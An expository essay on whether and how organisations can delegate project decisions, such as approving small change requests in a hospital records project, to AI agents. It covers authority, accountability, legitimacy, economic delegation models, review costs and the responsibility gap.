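# Delegating Project Decisions to AI Systems: Authority, Accountability and Legitimacy

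## Deciding, authorising and delegating in a project

A project is a temporary organisation that people set up to deliver something specific, such as a bridge or a new computer system, and then disband. Running one requires repeated decisions, including whether to fund it, which supplier to hire, what to drop when money runs short and whether to carry on. Someone holds the decision authority for each one, which is the recognised right to make that decision for the organisation so that others may act on it. Software has long helped to prepare project decisions, with schedules and cost forecasts, and to carry them out. AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and take actions through software tools, can also make the decisions.

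Whether an organisation can properly hand part of its decision-making to AI systems depends a good deal on how it gives anybody the right to decide. Economists, lawyers and project managers have all worked on this, but they use the same words differently. "Agent" causes the most confusion. In economics, an agent is someone who does work for another party, the principal, whose interests may differ and who cannot watch everything the agent does. In law, an agent is someone with the power to change the principal's legal position, such as by signing a contract in the principal's name. In computing, an agent is a program that pursues a goal with some independence. An AI agent that emails a supplier is an agent in the computing sense, but that alone does not determine whether its email binds the organisation.

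### How authority runs through a project

A project gets its authority from the organisation that funds it. The UK Government's *The Teal Book* (2026), a manual for running public projects, sets out the usual chain. A sponsoring body, which may be an executive board or a single senior official, appoints a sponsor, the executive who answers for the business case (the written justification of the project's costs and risks against its benefits). The British civil service calls this person the "senior responsible owner". A steering committee, also called a project board, supports the sponsor and takes decisions above the project manager's limits. The project manager runs the work day to day and answers to the sponsor, and managers of individual packages of work answer to the project manager.

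Two details of that chain matter once software enters it. The UK Government advises against making one person both sponsor and project manager, because that person would be judging work they run themselves. It also asks each project to settle in advance whether its board only advises the sponsor or takes some decisions itself, by consensus or by vote, a question that can otherwise stay unsettled for years.

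The project manager then receives limited authority. One limit is tolerance, which the UK Government's functional standard for project delivery (the rules behind the manual) defines as the deviation from a plan's time and cost targets that a manager may accept without escalating to the next level. Organisations can also set tolerances for quality, scope, benefits and risk.

Authority can also be limited by time. At a stage gate, a project needs formal approval to continue. The UK Government's *Programme and project life cycles* explains that decision-makers at a gate consider whether the next stage is justified, affordable and deliverable. Organisations can release only the money that the approved stage needs, so that a project manager never has authority over the whole budget at once. Before each gate except the first, reviewers who are normally independent of the work report on its condition.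 A large commitment in the middle of a stage, such as signing a major contract, may need its own decision point.

Between gates, most decisions concern changes. Once the parties have agreed a baseline (the approved scope, schedule and cost), anyone who wants to change it submits a change request. *What is change control?*, from APM, the British professional body for project managers, defines change control as the process for capturing, evaluating, and approving, rejecting or deferring all such requests. In practice, someone logs the request in a register, a named owner assesses its effects, and whoever has the authority decides. That person may approve with conditions, or approve the change but postpone the work.

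Sending every change request to the steering committee would be impractical, so committees delegate some of this power. In PRINCE2, a widely used project method, the project manager typically decides on small changes. According to O'Reilly's *Clarifying Some Key Points*, a chapter from a guide to the PRINCE2 exams, the decision returns to the board when a single change is too substantial or when small changes add up to the limit of the change budget. Some projects delegate to even lower levels. PRINCE2 wiki's *Change authority* gives an illustrative scheme with five levels, the lowest being the project's administrative support staff. In that scheme, the project manager may approve a change that affects only one product and costs under €400.

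The organisation running a project keeps a schedule, often called a "scheme of delegation", of who may commit how much money. NHSBT's *Scheme of Delegation cover report*, from the British blood and transplant service, proposed in 2024 that an investment committee should approve project spending between £0.5m and £3m. The level of approval can also depend on the kind of spending. Under Royal Devon NHS's *Scheme of Delegation*, which covers an English hospital trust, a business case of strategic importance goes to the trust's board, and one that takes money from existing spending also needs scrutiny at a higher level. Directors of big programmes get their own limits through the programme's business case. HM Treasury's *Treasury Approvals Process guidance* (2026) classes spending as "irregular" if it needed the Treasury's approval and went ahead without it, even if the purchase was sensible.

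### A hospital group and its small changes

Suppose a hospital group is replacing its patient-records system for £40m. The project manager may approve changes of up to £50,000 each and £500,000 in total per stage, and anything above those limits goes to the steering committee. Each year the project receives about 400 requests for changes costing under £10,000, such as an extra field on an admission form, a new report for a clinic or a different default on a prescribing screen. The people who need these changes have to wait for approval, and the approvals take up the project manager's time. The proposal is to let an AI agent approve these requests.

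AI agents in office workflows can already retrieve records, classify cases, update fields, send messages and complete defined classes of routine action without prior human approval, according to *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026). *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the firm Pactum AI already automates a long tail of supplier negotiations for companies such as Walmart.

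The £10,000 ceiling on each request does not limit the total. Four hundred requests just under the ceiling would come to nearly £4m a year, about eight times what the project manager may approve in a stage. At an average of £5,000, a hundred requests would use up the whole allowance in three months, after which even a £200 change would have to go to the steering committee. A year-long stage could cover all 400 requests only if they averaged £1,250 or less, and at £1,250 the project manager would have nothing left for larger changes. The AI agent would therefore need a running total shared with the project manager, as well as a limit per request. It would also need a way to notice when a £60,000 change has been split into seven smaller requests.

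Cost is also a poor guide to importance. Changing a default dose on a prescribing screen might cost £3,000 and affect every patient on a ward. Under the UK Government's guidance on change control, the decision-maker should have authority over the sum and should also own the items that the change affects, or get the agreement of whoever does. The guidance also calls for someone to review requests together, because two changes that are harmless separately can contradict each other, and because a rising number of changes is a sign that the plan is unstable. A project manager who reads eight requests a week notices some of this without trying. If an AI agent takes over the requests, someone has to make sure the project manager still gets that information.

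### Five things an AI system can do with a decision

"Letting AI make the decision" can mean several arrangements that give the AI very different amounts of authority. The table compares five of them, using a change request from the hospital project as an example.

| Involvement | What the AI agent does | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse | Works out the cost, the delay and which other parts of the system the change touches | It offers no view on whether to go ahead |
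| Recommend | Proposes approval, rejection or deferral, with reasons | Nobody may act on the proposal until someone with authority accepts it |
| Execute | Makes an approved change, or updates the plan and the register to match | It has no part in choosing whether the change happens |
| Decide | Settles whether the change goes ahead | It stays within its limits and cannot raise them |
| Authorise others | Gives a supplier, an employee or another AI system the right to act | It cannot give more than it holds, or give anything its own grant does not let it pass on |

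These are separate functions. A system can execute approved changes without deciding on any of them, or make decisions that people carry out. In the UK Government's *Governance and management*, approval means that the decision-makers find something acceptable, while authorisation gives a person or group the authority to do something, usually with conditions. A steering committee can therefore approve a project plan without authorising any work. With small changes the two usually come together, since an approved change goes straight to the supplier. So the hospital's AI agent would both decide on changes and, in a narrow way, authorise others to make them. It would need separate permission to let a second AI agent approve changes, because that would be subdelegation, the passing on of authority that was itself delegated.

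Sources disagree about whether a system that only makes recommendations holds any authority. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a working draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops technical standards for digital identity, Bucci and Lu argue that systems that analyse or recommend influence decisions without exercising authority, and that authority is involved only when a system commits resources or changes something. Trumpler and colleagues already count interpreting and prioritising information as a form of delegated authority. Bucci and Lu are formally right, because a recommendation doesn't permit anyone to act. But if the project manager accepts all 400 recommendations unread, the AI agent is in practice choosing the changes. Economists describe this gap by distinguishing formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority,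 actual influence over what is decided.

An organisation can gradually let an AI system act for it without anyone deciding that it should. Holmström describes an AI agent in a billing department that drafts replies to customers, which a member of staff checks and sends. Then someone adds a button that sends the draft with one click, and someone else lets the system close "routine" cases by itself. Each step looks like a convenience, but by the end the system is acting for the company. Holmström treats every such increase in independence as a new authorisation decision that needs its own evidence. This seems the right rule, though it would be tedious to follow for every small change.

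### Capability, permission and authority

The billing department mistakenly relied on technical access instead of making a decision about authority. Capability, permission and authority need to be kept separate. Capability is what a system can do well enough to be useful, permission is what its technical access lets it do, and authority is what the organisation has entitled it to do. The hospital's AI agent might be capable of judging a £200,000 change and hold a login that accepts entries of any size, but have authority to approve only changes of up to £10,000. Nothing in the software would then stop it from approving the £200,000 change.

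Bucci and Lu point out that people distinguish access from authority partly by habit. An employee with a key to the stockroom knows that the key alone does not give them permission to go in. Someone has to build this distinction into software. They add that access controls always simplify. For example, a login can record that a system may approve changes but omit the conditions under which the committee agreed to it. They recommend that a system refuse to act whenever it cannot confirm its authority, including during a network failure.

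Competence alone does not give an AI system authority to make project decisions. Holmström's argument rests on the unevenness of AI performance, where success at one step of a job is weak evidence of success at the next. An AI agent that costs changes accurately may still miss the one that breaks a clinical safety rule. But even a flawless system would not gain authority from its competence, just as a brilliant accountant from outside the hospital has no authority to sign its cheques.

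Trumpler and colleagues distinguish an AI agent's authority, meaning which decisions it may make, from its autonomy, meaning how independently it makes them. If the hospital's AI agent was allowed to approve small changes but consulted the project manager on each, it would have authority but little autonomy.

### Delegation and accountability

Delegation means giving a person or an AI system, the delegate, the right to decide within stated limits, while the giver stays answerable and can take the right back. Bucci and Lu hold that no automated system has authority of its own, so every approval by an AI agent must trace back through a chain of grants to someone entitled to make the first one. The hospital's steering committee could give the AI agent its £10,000 limit directly, or it could grant a limit to the project manager, who passes part of it on to the agent. The agent would behave the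 same either way, but the second route is subdelegation, which is valid only if the committee's grant allows it.

The terms of a delegation need more care for an AI system than for a person. Bucci and Lu argue that a human delegate copes with vague limits by using judgement or asking, and that automated systems cannot. That is truer of older rule-following software than of current AI agents, which do interpret loose instructions and can stop to ask. There is still reason to write the limits down, because an agent's reading of "minor change" may differ from the committee's, and the agent may apply it 400 times before anyone compares the two. Holmström proposes a written "delegation contract" for each workflow, covering what the system is for, what evidence it needs, what makes it stop and call a person, and when the organisation must renew the system's authority. The hospital's contract might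 send any request that changes prescribing to a person, and might suspend the arrangement when the underlying model changes until someone has tested it again. The terms should also settle whether an approval counts if the project manager revokes the authority while it is going through.

By definition, whoever delegates a decision remains accountable for it. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article on the European Union that scholars now use far more widely, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* sets out the same relationship in three steps and notes that the consequences can be good as well as bad. Suppose a small approved change stops laboratory results from reaching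 one ward. The steering committee is the forum. The AI agent can supply a log, and even a fluent account of its reasons, but it is less clear what consequences it could face. The hospital can switch it off, but switching off a faulty machine is not normally considered holding it to account. The project manager can be questioned, judged and removed, and so fits the whole description.

A much-quoted page, said to come from IBM training material of 1979, turns this into a prohibition. It states that "a computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that it "must never make a management decision". The page may well be genuine, but no one can currently show that it is. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a Twitter post of February 2017, whose author later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched the collection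 several times and did not find it, though IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, on IBM's own website, attributes the line to "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but provides no document to support this.

The slogan's conclusion follows only if whoever makes a decision must also be the one who answers for it. A contributor to Metabunk, an internet forum that examines doubtful claims, objected that whoever delegated authority to the computer is certainly accountable. Organisations routinely work this way, as when a project manager answers for a clerk's approvals. But the clerk can answer too, so there are two people to question instead of the one who remains when the work is delegated to an AI agent. It is more useful to ask whether one person is enough for a £3,000 change, and whether one is still enough for a £3m change, than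 to apply the slogan to both.

### Legitimacy

Even when an AI agent has been properly authorised, nurses may resist its decisions because they think a machine should not rule on their requests. Legitimacy can mean being rightfully entitled to decide (the normative sense) or being accepted as entitled by the people affected (the perceived sense). Bucci and Lu use the normative sense when they call authority the legitimate right to act. Sociologists mostly study perceived legitimacy, and the standard division into three kinds is Mark Suchman's, from 1995. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, as when clinics accept the AI agent because their changes come through in an hour instead of three weeks. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the arrangement is right, perhaps because the rules are public and a refused clinic can appeal to a person. Cognitive legitimacy exists when people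 no longer think about whether to accept the arrangement, because it makes sense to them or they cannot imagine another.

Evidence about one sense of legitimacy does not settle the other. A survey could find that every ward is content with the AI agent even though the project manager had no right to hand over the approvals. The reverse also happens, when a committee properly authorises the agent but the wards route their requests around it. Cognitive legitimacy is the hardest to check, because the people who would need to complain no longer notice anything to complain about. After a few years, hospital staff might think as little about what approves a new form field as shoppers do about what approves a card payment, whether or not anyone had validly authorised it.

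## Economic models of when to delegate a decision

Economists mostly treat delegation as a trade-off. A manager who keeps a decision may get it wrong for lack of information, but delegating it may produce a decision that suits someone else. Most of their models predate AI agents and describe a boss (the principal) and a human subordinate. The models apply only partly to the hospital's AI agent, but the ways they fail to fit are often useful too.

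### Moving the knowledge or moving the decision

*Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) distinguishes specific knowledge, which is hard to pass on, from general knowledge, such as prices and quantities, which is easy to pass on. A nurse's understanding of why an admission form slows down the night shift is specific. To use it, the hospital can either get that knowledge to whoever makes the decision or let the nurse decide. Passing on the knowledge is harder than it looks because nobody can tell beforehand which detail will matter. To be sure of including the right one, the nurse would have to report many that turn out to be irrelevant.

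Delegating a decision also has a cost, because the delegate may have different aims. Jensen and Meckling call this agency cost, and include in it both the spending on controls and the losses that the controls fail to prevent. As a decision moves down the hierarchy, poor information does less harm and agency cost grows. The best level for the decision is the one where moving it one more step down would add as much agency cost as it would remove in harm from poor information. Even at that level, poor information and conflicting aims each lead to some bad decisions, so a few bad approvals by an AI agent would not prove that the hospital was wrong to delegate.

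Technology that makes information easier to share can move decisions towards headquarters or away from it. Jensen and Meckling give two American retailers as examples. Mrs. Fields' Cookies used computers to collect detailed data from its shops, and headquarters then directed them almost hour by hour. J.C. Penney used satellite television to show goods to its store managers, who then chose their own stock. An AI system that summarises 400 change requests for the project manager resembles the Mrs. Fields system. One that applies the steering committee's priorities and approves requests itself is closer to J.C. Penney's. The same AI technology can support both arrangements, so it does not by itself determine who should make the decision.

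An AI agent has no career interests, but it can still pursue the wrong aim. Jensen and Meckling observe that a division told to minimise costs tends to let quality slip. Similarly, an AI agent tuned by its supplier to clear requests quickly would probably approve too many. They also hold that a control system needs both a measure of performance and rewards or punishments tied to it. The hospital can still measure an AI agent's performance, but it has few ways to reward or punish the agent beyond retuning it, restricting it or switching it off.

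### Who really decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models the gap between the official right to decide and actual influence. A superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several options is best, which takes effort that both dislike. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior succeeds, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because his choice is on average better for her than a guess or doing nothing. So the subordinate decides in a share (1 − E) × e of cases, even though he has no formal right to decide.

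The better a delegate is at finding the answer, the less a project manager gains by investigating for herself. Let α be the share of her best possible gain that she gets when the delegate has his way, and e the probability that he finds the answer. Her benefit from investigating is then proportional to 1 − αe. If α is 0.9, this figure is 0.55 with a delegate who finds the answer half the time and about 0.15, roughly a quarter as much, with an AI agent that finds it 95% of the time. If she investigates one request in ten, the AI agent settles about 85% of all requests, while her signature appears on every one. Given what her time is worth, accepting requests unread is her best choice, and the case for it gets stronger as the AI agent improves.

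Control over the options has the same effect. A manager who lacks the time to study eleven suppliers chooses from the three that an AI system shortlists. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate's real authority grows when the superior has many subordinates to oversee and when decisions are urgent. The hospital's small changes are similarly numerous and wanted quickly. Aghion and Tirole also suggest ways to detect real authority, such as counting how often the superior overrules the subordinate (allowing for proposals the subordinate held back because he expected a refusal) or seeing whose favour people in the organisation seek. If clinics begin wording their requests to please the AI agent, that suggests the agent has real authority.

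Aghion and Tirole point out that an uninformed superior can still refuse to sign until the subordinate supplies checkable evidence that his proposal is not one of the harmful ones. The project manager could demand proof that a change does not alter the prescribing screens, then sign without reading the rest. That takes a minute and guards against the error she most fears.

Their main argument for giving up formal authority is that it encourages initiative. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him stops investigating, so they conclude that a well-designed firm keeps its bosses overloaded to make its promise not to interfere credible. This argument does not obviously apply to an AI agent, which can study its 400th request as thoroughly as its first even if the project manager has rejected every one before it. The hospital can overrule the agent without discouraging it, which removes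 one of the two main reasons to delegate in their model.

### A biased delegate against an uninformed manager

*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) works through the simplest case of a model that shows how much bias a manager should tolerate. Suppose a clinic asks for money, and the right sum is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £10,000. We can put that range on a scale from 0 to 1 and measure the loss from a wrong decision as the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

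A project manager who knows nothing about the request does best to award the midpoint, £5,000. Her average loss is then the variance of a uniform distribution, 1/12. A delegate who knows the right sum but always awards b too much causes a loss of b². Delegating is therefore better when b² is less than 1/12, which means b is below about 0.29. For example, the manager does better to delegate to someone who always awards £2,800 too much (b = 0.28) than to decide without information.

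She could also keep the decision and ask the delegate for advice. But if she believed a precise figure, a delegate who wanted £1,000 too much would add £1,000 to it. She would expect that and discount the figure, and he would expect the discount. In equilibrium, only rough statements are credible. With a bias of £1,000, the most he can credibly tell her is whether the right sum is under or over £3,000, and she then awards the middle of the band, £1,500 or £6,500. A delegate who knows that the right sum is exactly £3,000 wants £4,000, which is equally far from both awards. If the right sum is lower he prefers the smaller award, and if it is higher he prefers the larger one, so he has no reason to lie.

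Delegation always leaves the manager with a smaller loss than informative advice of this kind. If the delegate can credibly distinguish N bands, the manager's loss from relying on advice is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, compared with b² from delegating. With two bands, the loss from advice is 1/48 + b², which is 1/48 more than the loss from delegating whatever the bias. With three or more bands, the second term alone is larger than b². Once the bias reaches a quarter of the range, advice carries no information, but delegating is still better than deciding without information until the bias reaches about 0.29 of the range.

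Delegating with a ceiling does better still. Ottaviani, following Bengt Holmström, gives the best ceiling as 1 − b, so a delegate who is £1,000 too generous may award up to £9,000. The table converts each loss into a typical error (the root mean square) in pounds for the hospital example.

| Delegate's bias | Manager decides alone | Manager takes advice | Delegate decides | Delegate decides under the best ceiling |
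|---|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | £2,890 | £1,260 | £500 | £480 |
| £1,000 | £2,890 | £1,760 | £1,000 | £930 |
| £2,000 | £2,890 | £2,470 | £2,000 | £1,710 |
| £2,700 | £2,890 | £2,890 | £2,700 | £2,160 |
| £3,500 | £2,890 | £2,890 | £3,500 | £2,560 |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal does better to delegate a decision than to ask for advice, provided that the two parties' aims are close enough. He also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. A delegate who expects a veto proposes what the principal will accept, so the decision doesn't reflect everything the delegate knows.

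An AI delegate also makes random errors that average zero. If these have variance s² and are unrelated to the right answer, its loss is b² + s², and it beats the uninformed manager when b² + s² is below 1/12. If the AI's bias is £1,000, the hospital could tolerate random errors of about £2,700. Ottaviani models a delegate who sees the truth with probability t and a random number otherwise, and who allows for this by moving his decision towards the midpoint. The largest bias the manager should tolerate then falls to 0.29 × t, and delegation still beats advice whenever advice would be informative.

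That last result assumes an adviser who distorts his advice to get his way. An AI system whose training makes it £1,000 too generous may report the same inflated figure whatever the manager does with it. Once she has measured the bias, she can subtract £1,000 from every recommendation, and using the advice then takes only her time. So the case for letting an AI agent decide small changes depends much less on distorted advice than Dessein's result suggests, and much more on the time a person would spend reading 400 recommendations.

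### The people around the AI agent

People's initiative matters again when they work alongside the AI system. In 2020, Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans modelled an organisation that must give a decision either to a person or to an AI system. The AI system's choices match the organisation's interests more closely, but the person will learn about the options only if that knowledge is likely to affect the decision. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), summarising the work, compares the danger to people falling asleep at the wheel. When the organisation needs the person's effort, it becomes more likely to give the person the authority. It may even benefit from spending less on making the AI system reliable, or from adopting a biased one, because an imperfect system leaves the person a reason to learn about the options.

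The concern behind the model's result is sound. If the AI agent settles every routine change, the staff who used to assess these changes will gradually lose their knowledge of how the screens fit together, and the agent is supposed to send the hard cases to those same staff. But deliberately buying a worse system would be an odd recommendation for a hospital, and the model does not imply that it is the right choice in general.

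In *AI as Strategist*, which he calls a thought experiment, Gans (2025) considers an AI in charge of strategy and concludes that formal control is worth most where people disagree with whoever sets the direction. People follow the AI anyway when they find its analysis convincing, so it needs the least formal authority where its analysis is strongest. Gans assumes that AI is strong where data are plentiful and less credible where judgement matters. He recommends giving the system more authority as it proves itself.

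### Authority that follows the evidence

In the model in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026), the organisation acts on a weighted average of two recommendations for each decision, one from the AI and a reference recommendation from a process it has already validated. The AI's recommendation has a weight α between 0 and 1. At 0 the AI has no influence, and at 1 the organisation does whatever the AI recommends.

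The weight changes as evidence arrives. The organisation assigns probabilities to the conditions it may be in, such as a calm or a turbulent market, and updates them by Bayes' rule. Dixon combines three quantities into a measure of risk: how spread out those beliefs are, how sharply they have just shifted, and how much the organisation would lose in each condition. The policy then sets the weight that gives the best expected result over time, after penalties for risk, for departing from the reference and for intervening. The penalty for uncertain beliefs is multiplied by α, so it applies only to the extent that the organisation relies on the AI. The AI's reported confidence is recorded separately, and high confidence alone does not give the AI more authority.

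Dixon compared this with five simpler policies, including a fixed weight and a rule that trusts the AI above a confidence threshold, using simulations and a replay of historical market data. Dixon's policy scored highest when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a policy that quickly shrank back to the reference did best when the AI was persistently poor. The scoring favoured Dixon's policy because it used the governance objective that the policy was built to maximise. The setting was also investment, where it makes sense to follow a recommendation partway. For yes-or-no approvals, like whether a hospital adds a field to a form, the policy would have to adjust something else, such as the agent's spending limit or the share of its approvals that a person checks.

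### What review is worth at the hospital

Reviewing an approval is worthwhile only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review. The expected saving is the error rate multiplied by the loss from an error and by the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose 2% of the AI agent's approvals are wrong, each wrong approval costs the hospital £6,000, and a review takes £40 of the project manager's time. If reviewers catch half the errors, each review saves an average of 2% × £6,000 × 50% = £60, for a net gain of £20. If they catch 20%, it saves £24, for a net loss of £16. Over 400 requests a year, reviewing gains the hospital £8,000 in the first case and loses it £6,400 in the second.

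Review breaks even if it catches one in three AI errors, and experiments can measure how many people actually catch. The calculation omits the clinics' waiting time and the good approvals that a hurried reviewer overturns, both of which count against reviewing everything. It supports choosing which decisions to review by how serious an error would be. If a wrong change to a prescribing screen would cost £60,000, a review that catches only 20% of errors still saves £240.

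The error rate is also uncertain, but the hospital can update its estimate using a simple version of Dixon's approach. Suppose its initial estimate is given the weight of 100 past approvals, two of them wrong, and it then checks the next 100 thoroughly. If it finds no errors, its estimate falls to 2 in 200, or 1%. A review that catches half the errors then saves only £30, so reviewing everything is no longer worthwhile. If it finds five errors, the estimate rises to 3.5%, a review saves £105, and the agent should lose some of its freedom. The check has to be more careful than an ordinary review, because a reviewer who misses half the errors will also report half the true rate.

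If the hospital then stops checking approvals altogether, it can't tell whether the error rate has changed. Thoroughly checking one approval in twenty might cost £800 a year at the same £40 each, but if the error rate had risen to 3.5%, those 20 checks would find no errors about half the time. Checking one in four would cost £4,000 a year and find no errors only about 3% of the time.

Another arrangement lets the AI agent act without prior approval and its superior reverse the decision afterwards. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. The superior will reverse a decision only when leaving it in place would do more harm than undoing it. This suits a new form field, which the supplier can remove in an afternoon, but is less suited to a changed default dose, which patients may receive before anyone checks it.

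### A cap on the total

The 400 small changes could together commit up to £4m, a tenth of the project's budget, so the AI agent needs a cumulative cap as well as its limit per request. The cap matters even when no single approval looks wrong. If the agent's random errors are typically £2,000 and independent of one another, they mostly cancel, and the total over 400 approvals is typically out by £40,000. A steady bias of £1,000 per approval, however, would add up to £400,000, four-fifths of the total the project manager may approve in a stage.

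Suppose the steering committee gives the agent £300,000 of the project manager's £500,000 for a year-long stage, released at £25,000 a month. That leaves her £200,000 for larger changes. The agent can then spend at most £25,000 in a month, whereas a limit per decision alone would allow about £330,000. Jensen and Meckling warn that rules fixed in advance exclude good choices along with bad ones, and a cap does this by stopping any request that arrives after the money runs out. When the agent reaches the cap, it should pass further requests to the project manager, with a list of what it has already approved, instead of rejecting them.

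### Where the models fit badly

Most of these calculations require the bias to be known. Ottaviani considers a manager who knows the size of the delegate's bias but not its direction, so the delegate is as likely to be too stingy as too generous. Asking for advice then works better than simple delegation and as well as delegation under the best limits. The manager follows the advice except at the extremes. A hospital with a newly installed AI agent is closer to this situation than to the simple case with a threshold of 0.29, and it may not know the size of the bias either. It therefore has good reason to begin with recommendations and measure them.

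Assuming that errors are independent is more dangerous. Copies of one model share their training and so tend to make the same mistakes, and a single AI agent that misreads a rule will misread it on every request where the rule applies. If any two of the 400 errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the typical total error rises from £40,000 to about £256,000. Correlated errors also make it less effective to check one AI system with another. Two systems that each err 2% of the time, independently, would both be wrong on one request in 2,500. If the second is a copy of the first and repeats half its mistakes, both would be wrong on one in 100. The project manager's errors are likely to differ from the AI system's.

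All of these models also assume that the decision is the principal's to delegate. Jensen and Meckling explicitly use "right" without normative content, to mean the power to make a decision and have it take effect. The calculations can therefore show that letting the AI agent approve small changes is prudent for the hospital, but not that it is rightful. The £6,000 in the review calculation is the hospital's loss, and it includes harm to a patient only to the extent that the hospital pays for it.

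## Arguments about responsibility and legitimate authority

The hospital could be wrong to put an AI agent in charge even if the agent saved it money. Philosophers who object to machines making decisions mostly worry that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what the machine does, and that the people it affects cannot challenge it. These worries come from writing about robots, weapons and government, so they need testing on ordinary project decisions, such as whether to approve a change request.

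### The responsibility gap

In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines break the usual way of assigning responsibility. Normally a manufacturer specifies how a machine behaves, and whoever operates it accepts responsibility for using it that way. If you burn your house down with a candle, that is your fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame. Matthias thinks neither rule fits a machine that changes its behaviour as it works. One of his examples is a lift system that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, at the cost of an important meeting. His argument runs roughly as follows:

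1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict what it will do in a particular case.
3. So neither of them has enough control over what it does in that case.
4. So it is unfair to hold anyone responsible for it.

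The hospital's AI agent differs somewhat from the lift. Most AI agents run on a model whose training ended before the customer received it, so the agent does not usually change between requests. But nobody wrote its rules line by line, and neither the supplier nor the project manager can predict how it will interpret an oddly worded request, so the premise about prediction still holds.

The usual reply is that whoever delegated the decision is responsible for choosing the delegate, setting its limits and supervising it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supports this with two examples of people who are responsible for an outcome they don't control when it happens. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin can't predict how it will land, but can't blame the coin for the result. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving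 safely at the moment of the crash, but is still responsible because of the earlier choice to drink.

If 2% of the AI agent's approvals are wrong, as in the earlier calculation, the project manager should expect about eight bad approvals a year. She cannot know which eight, but she can decide whether the hospital can bear them and limit how much harm each one does. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that a machine will avoid errors. He is right about the individual case, since it would be unfair to blame her for not foreseeing that request 212 would go wrong. But it is fair to hold her responsible for accepting eight errors a year. Matthias comes close to this view in a note, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

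The reply does not cover errors that nobody had reason to expect. Suppose the project manager tested the agent on old requests, set sensible limits and checked a quarter of its approvals. The supplier then changes the underlying model without telling her, and the agent begins to treat any request marked "urgent" as if a clinician had already checked it for safety. She is like a driver whose tea someone has drugged, another case that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss, and the blame moves to the supplier. If the supplier also took reasonable care, there may be nobody to blame. Matthias points out that societies already live with blameless accidents and spread the cost through taxes and insurance. The hospital can similarly settle in advance who pays and who investigates. The project manager may owe the steering committee an explanation and a repair even if she is blameless.

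Once the hospital learns how the word "urgent" affects its agent, it can foresee further errors of this kind, and if it changes nothing, it is at fault for the next such approval. So the responsibility gap exists, but it is much smaller than Matthias suggests, provided that someone investigates unexpected errors.

### Control without approving every decision

The reply also assumes that the person who delegated understood what they were delegating to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to say what that takes in their work on autonomous weapons. Governments and campaigners had widely agreed on the principle of "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but not on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough, since that person might only press a button when a light comes on. They also think a system can be under human control without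 a person approving each action, if it meets two conditions.

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of its environment, and to keep doing so when circumstances change. For example, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow. It labeled images correctly until someone showed it a husky in the snow. An AI agent tested on past change requests could make the same mistake by learning that low-cost requests are harmless, which is usually but not always true.

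The hospital can test whether the agent tracks the hospital's reasons by altering requests. For example, if the agent approves a request for a new field on an admission form, the hospital can rewrite the request so that the field also changes a default dose. The agent should then refuse it or pass it to a person. If the hospital instead changes only the clinic's name in the original, or makes the wording more confident, the agent should still approve it.

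Somebody still has to decide whose reasons count. A clinic wants its form quickly, the steering committee wants to protect the budget, and the pharmacists care about the prescribing screens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't settle whose reasons should count, and they accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while serving bad ends. They also suggest changing a system's surroundings when it can't track something important, as a city might give driverless cars their own lanes. For the hospital, that would mean keeping prescribing changes out of the agent's queue.

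The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The same person must understand both. Suppose the supplier's engineers know that the agent confuses two kinds of prescribing form, but assume the hospital will catch the mistakes. The project manager knows that she answers for the approvals, but thinks the agent is better than it is. No one understands both, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that the hospital has a responsibility gap.

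The tracing condition is more reasonably read as requiring that someone understand how the agent behaves on this job. A stricter reading would rule out every AI agent, because nobody fully understands a large AI model. The project manager can get the necessary understanding from test results on a few hundred old requests and a list of known failures, and on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account the supplier has a duty to make such checking possible. An afternoon's training with a certificate at the end would not be enough. The weakness of both conditions is that they set no thresholds, so the hospital has to decide how much responsiveness and understanding is enough.

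### Taking the blame without having had control

The principle that whoever delegates a decision answers for it can also become an excuse for blaming whoever is closest. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how responsibility for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over the automated system involved. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

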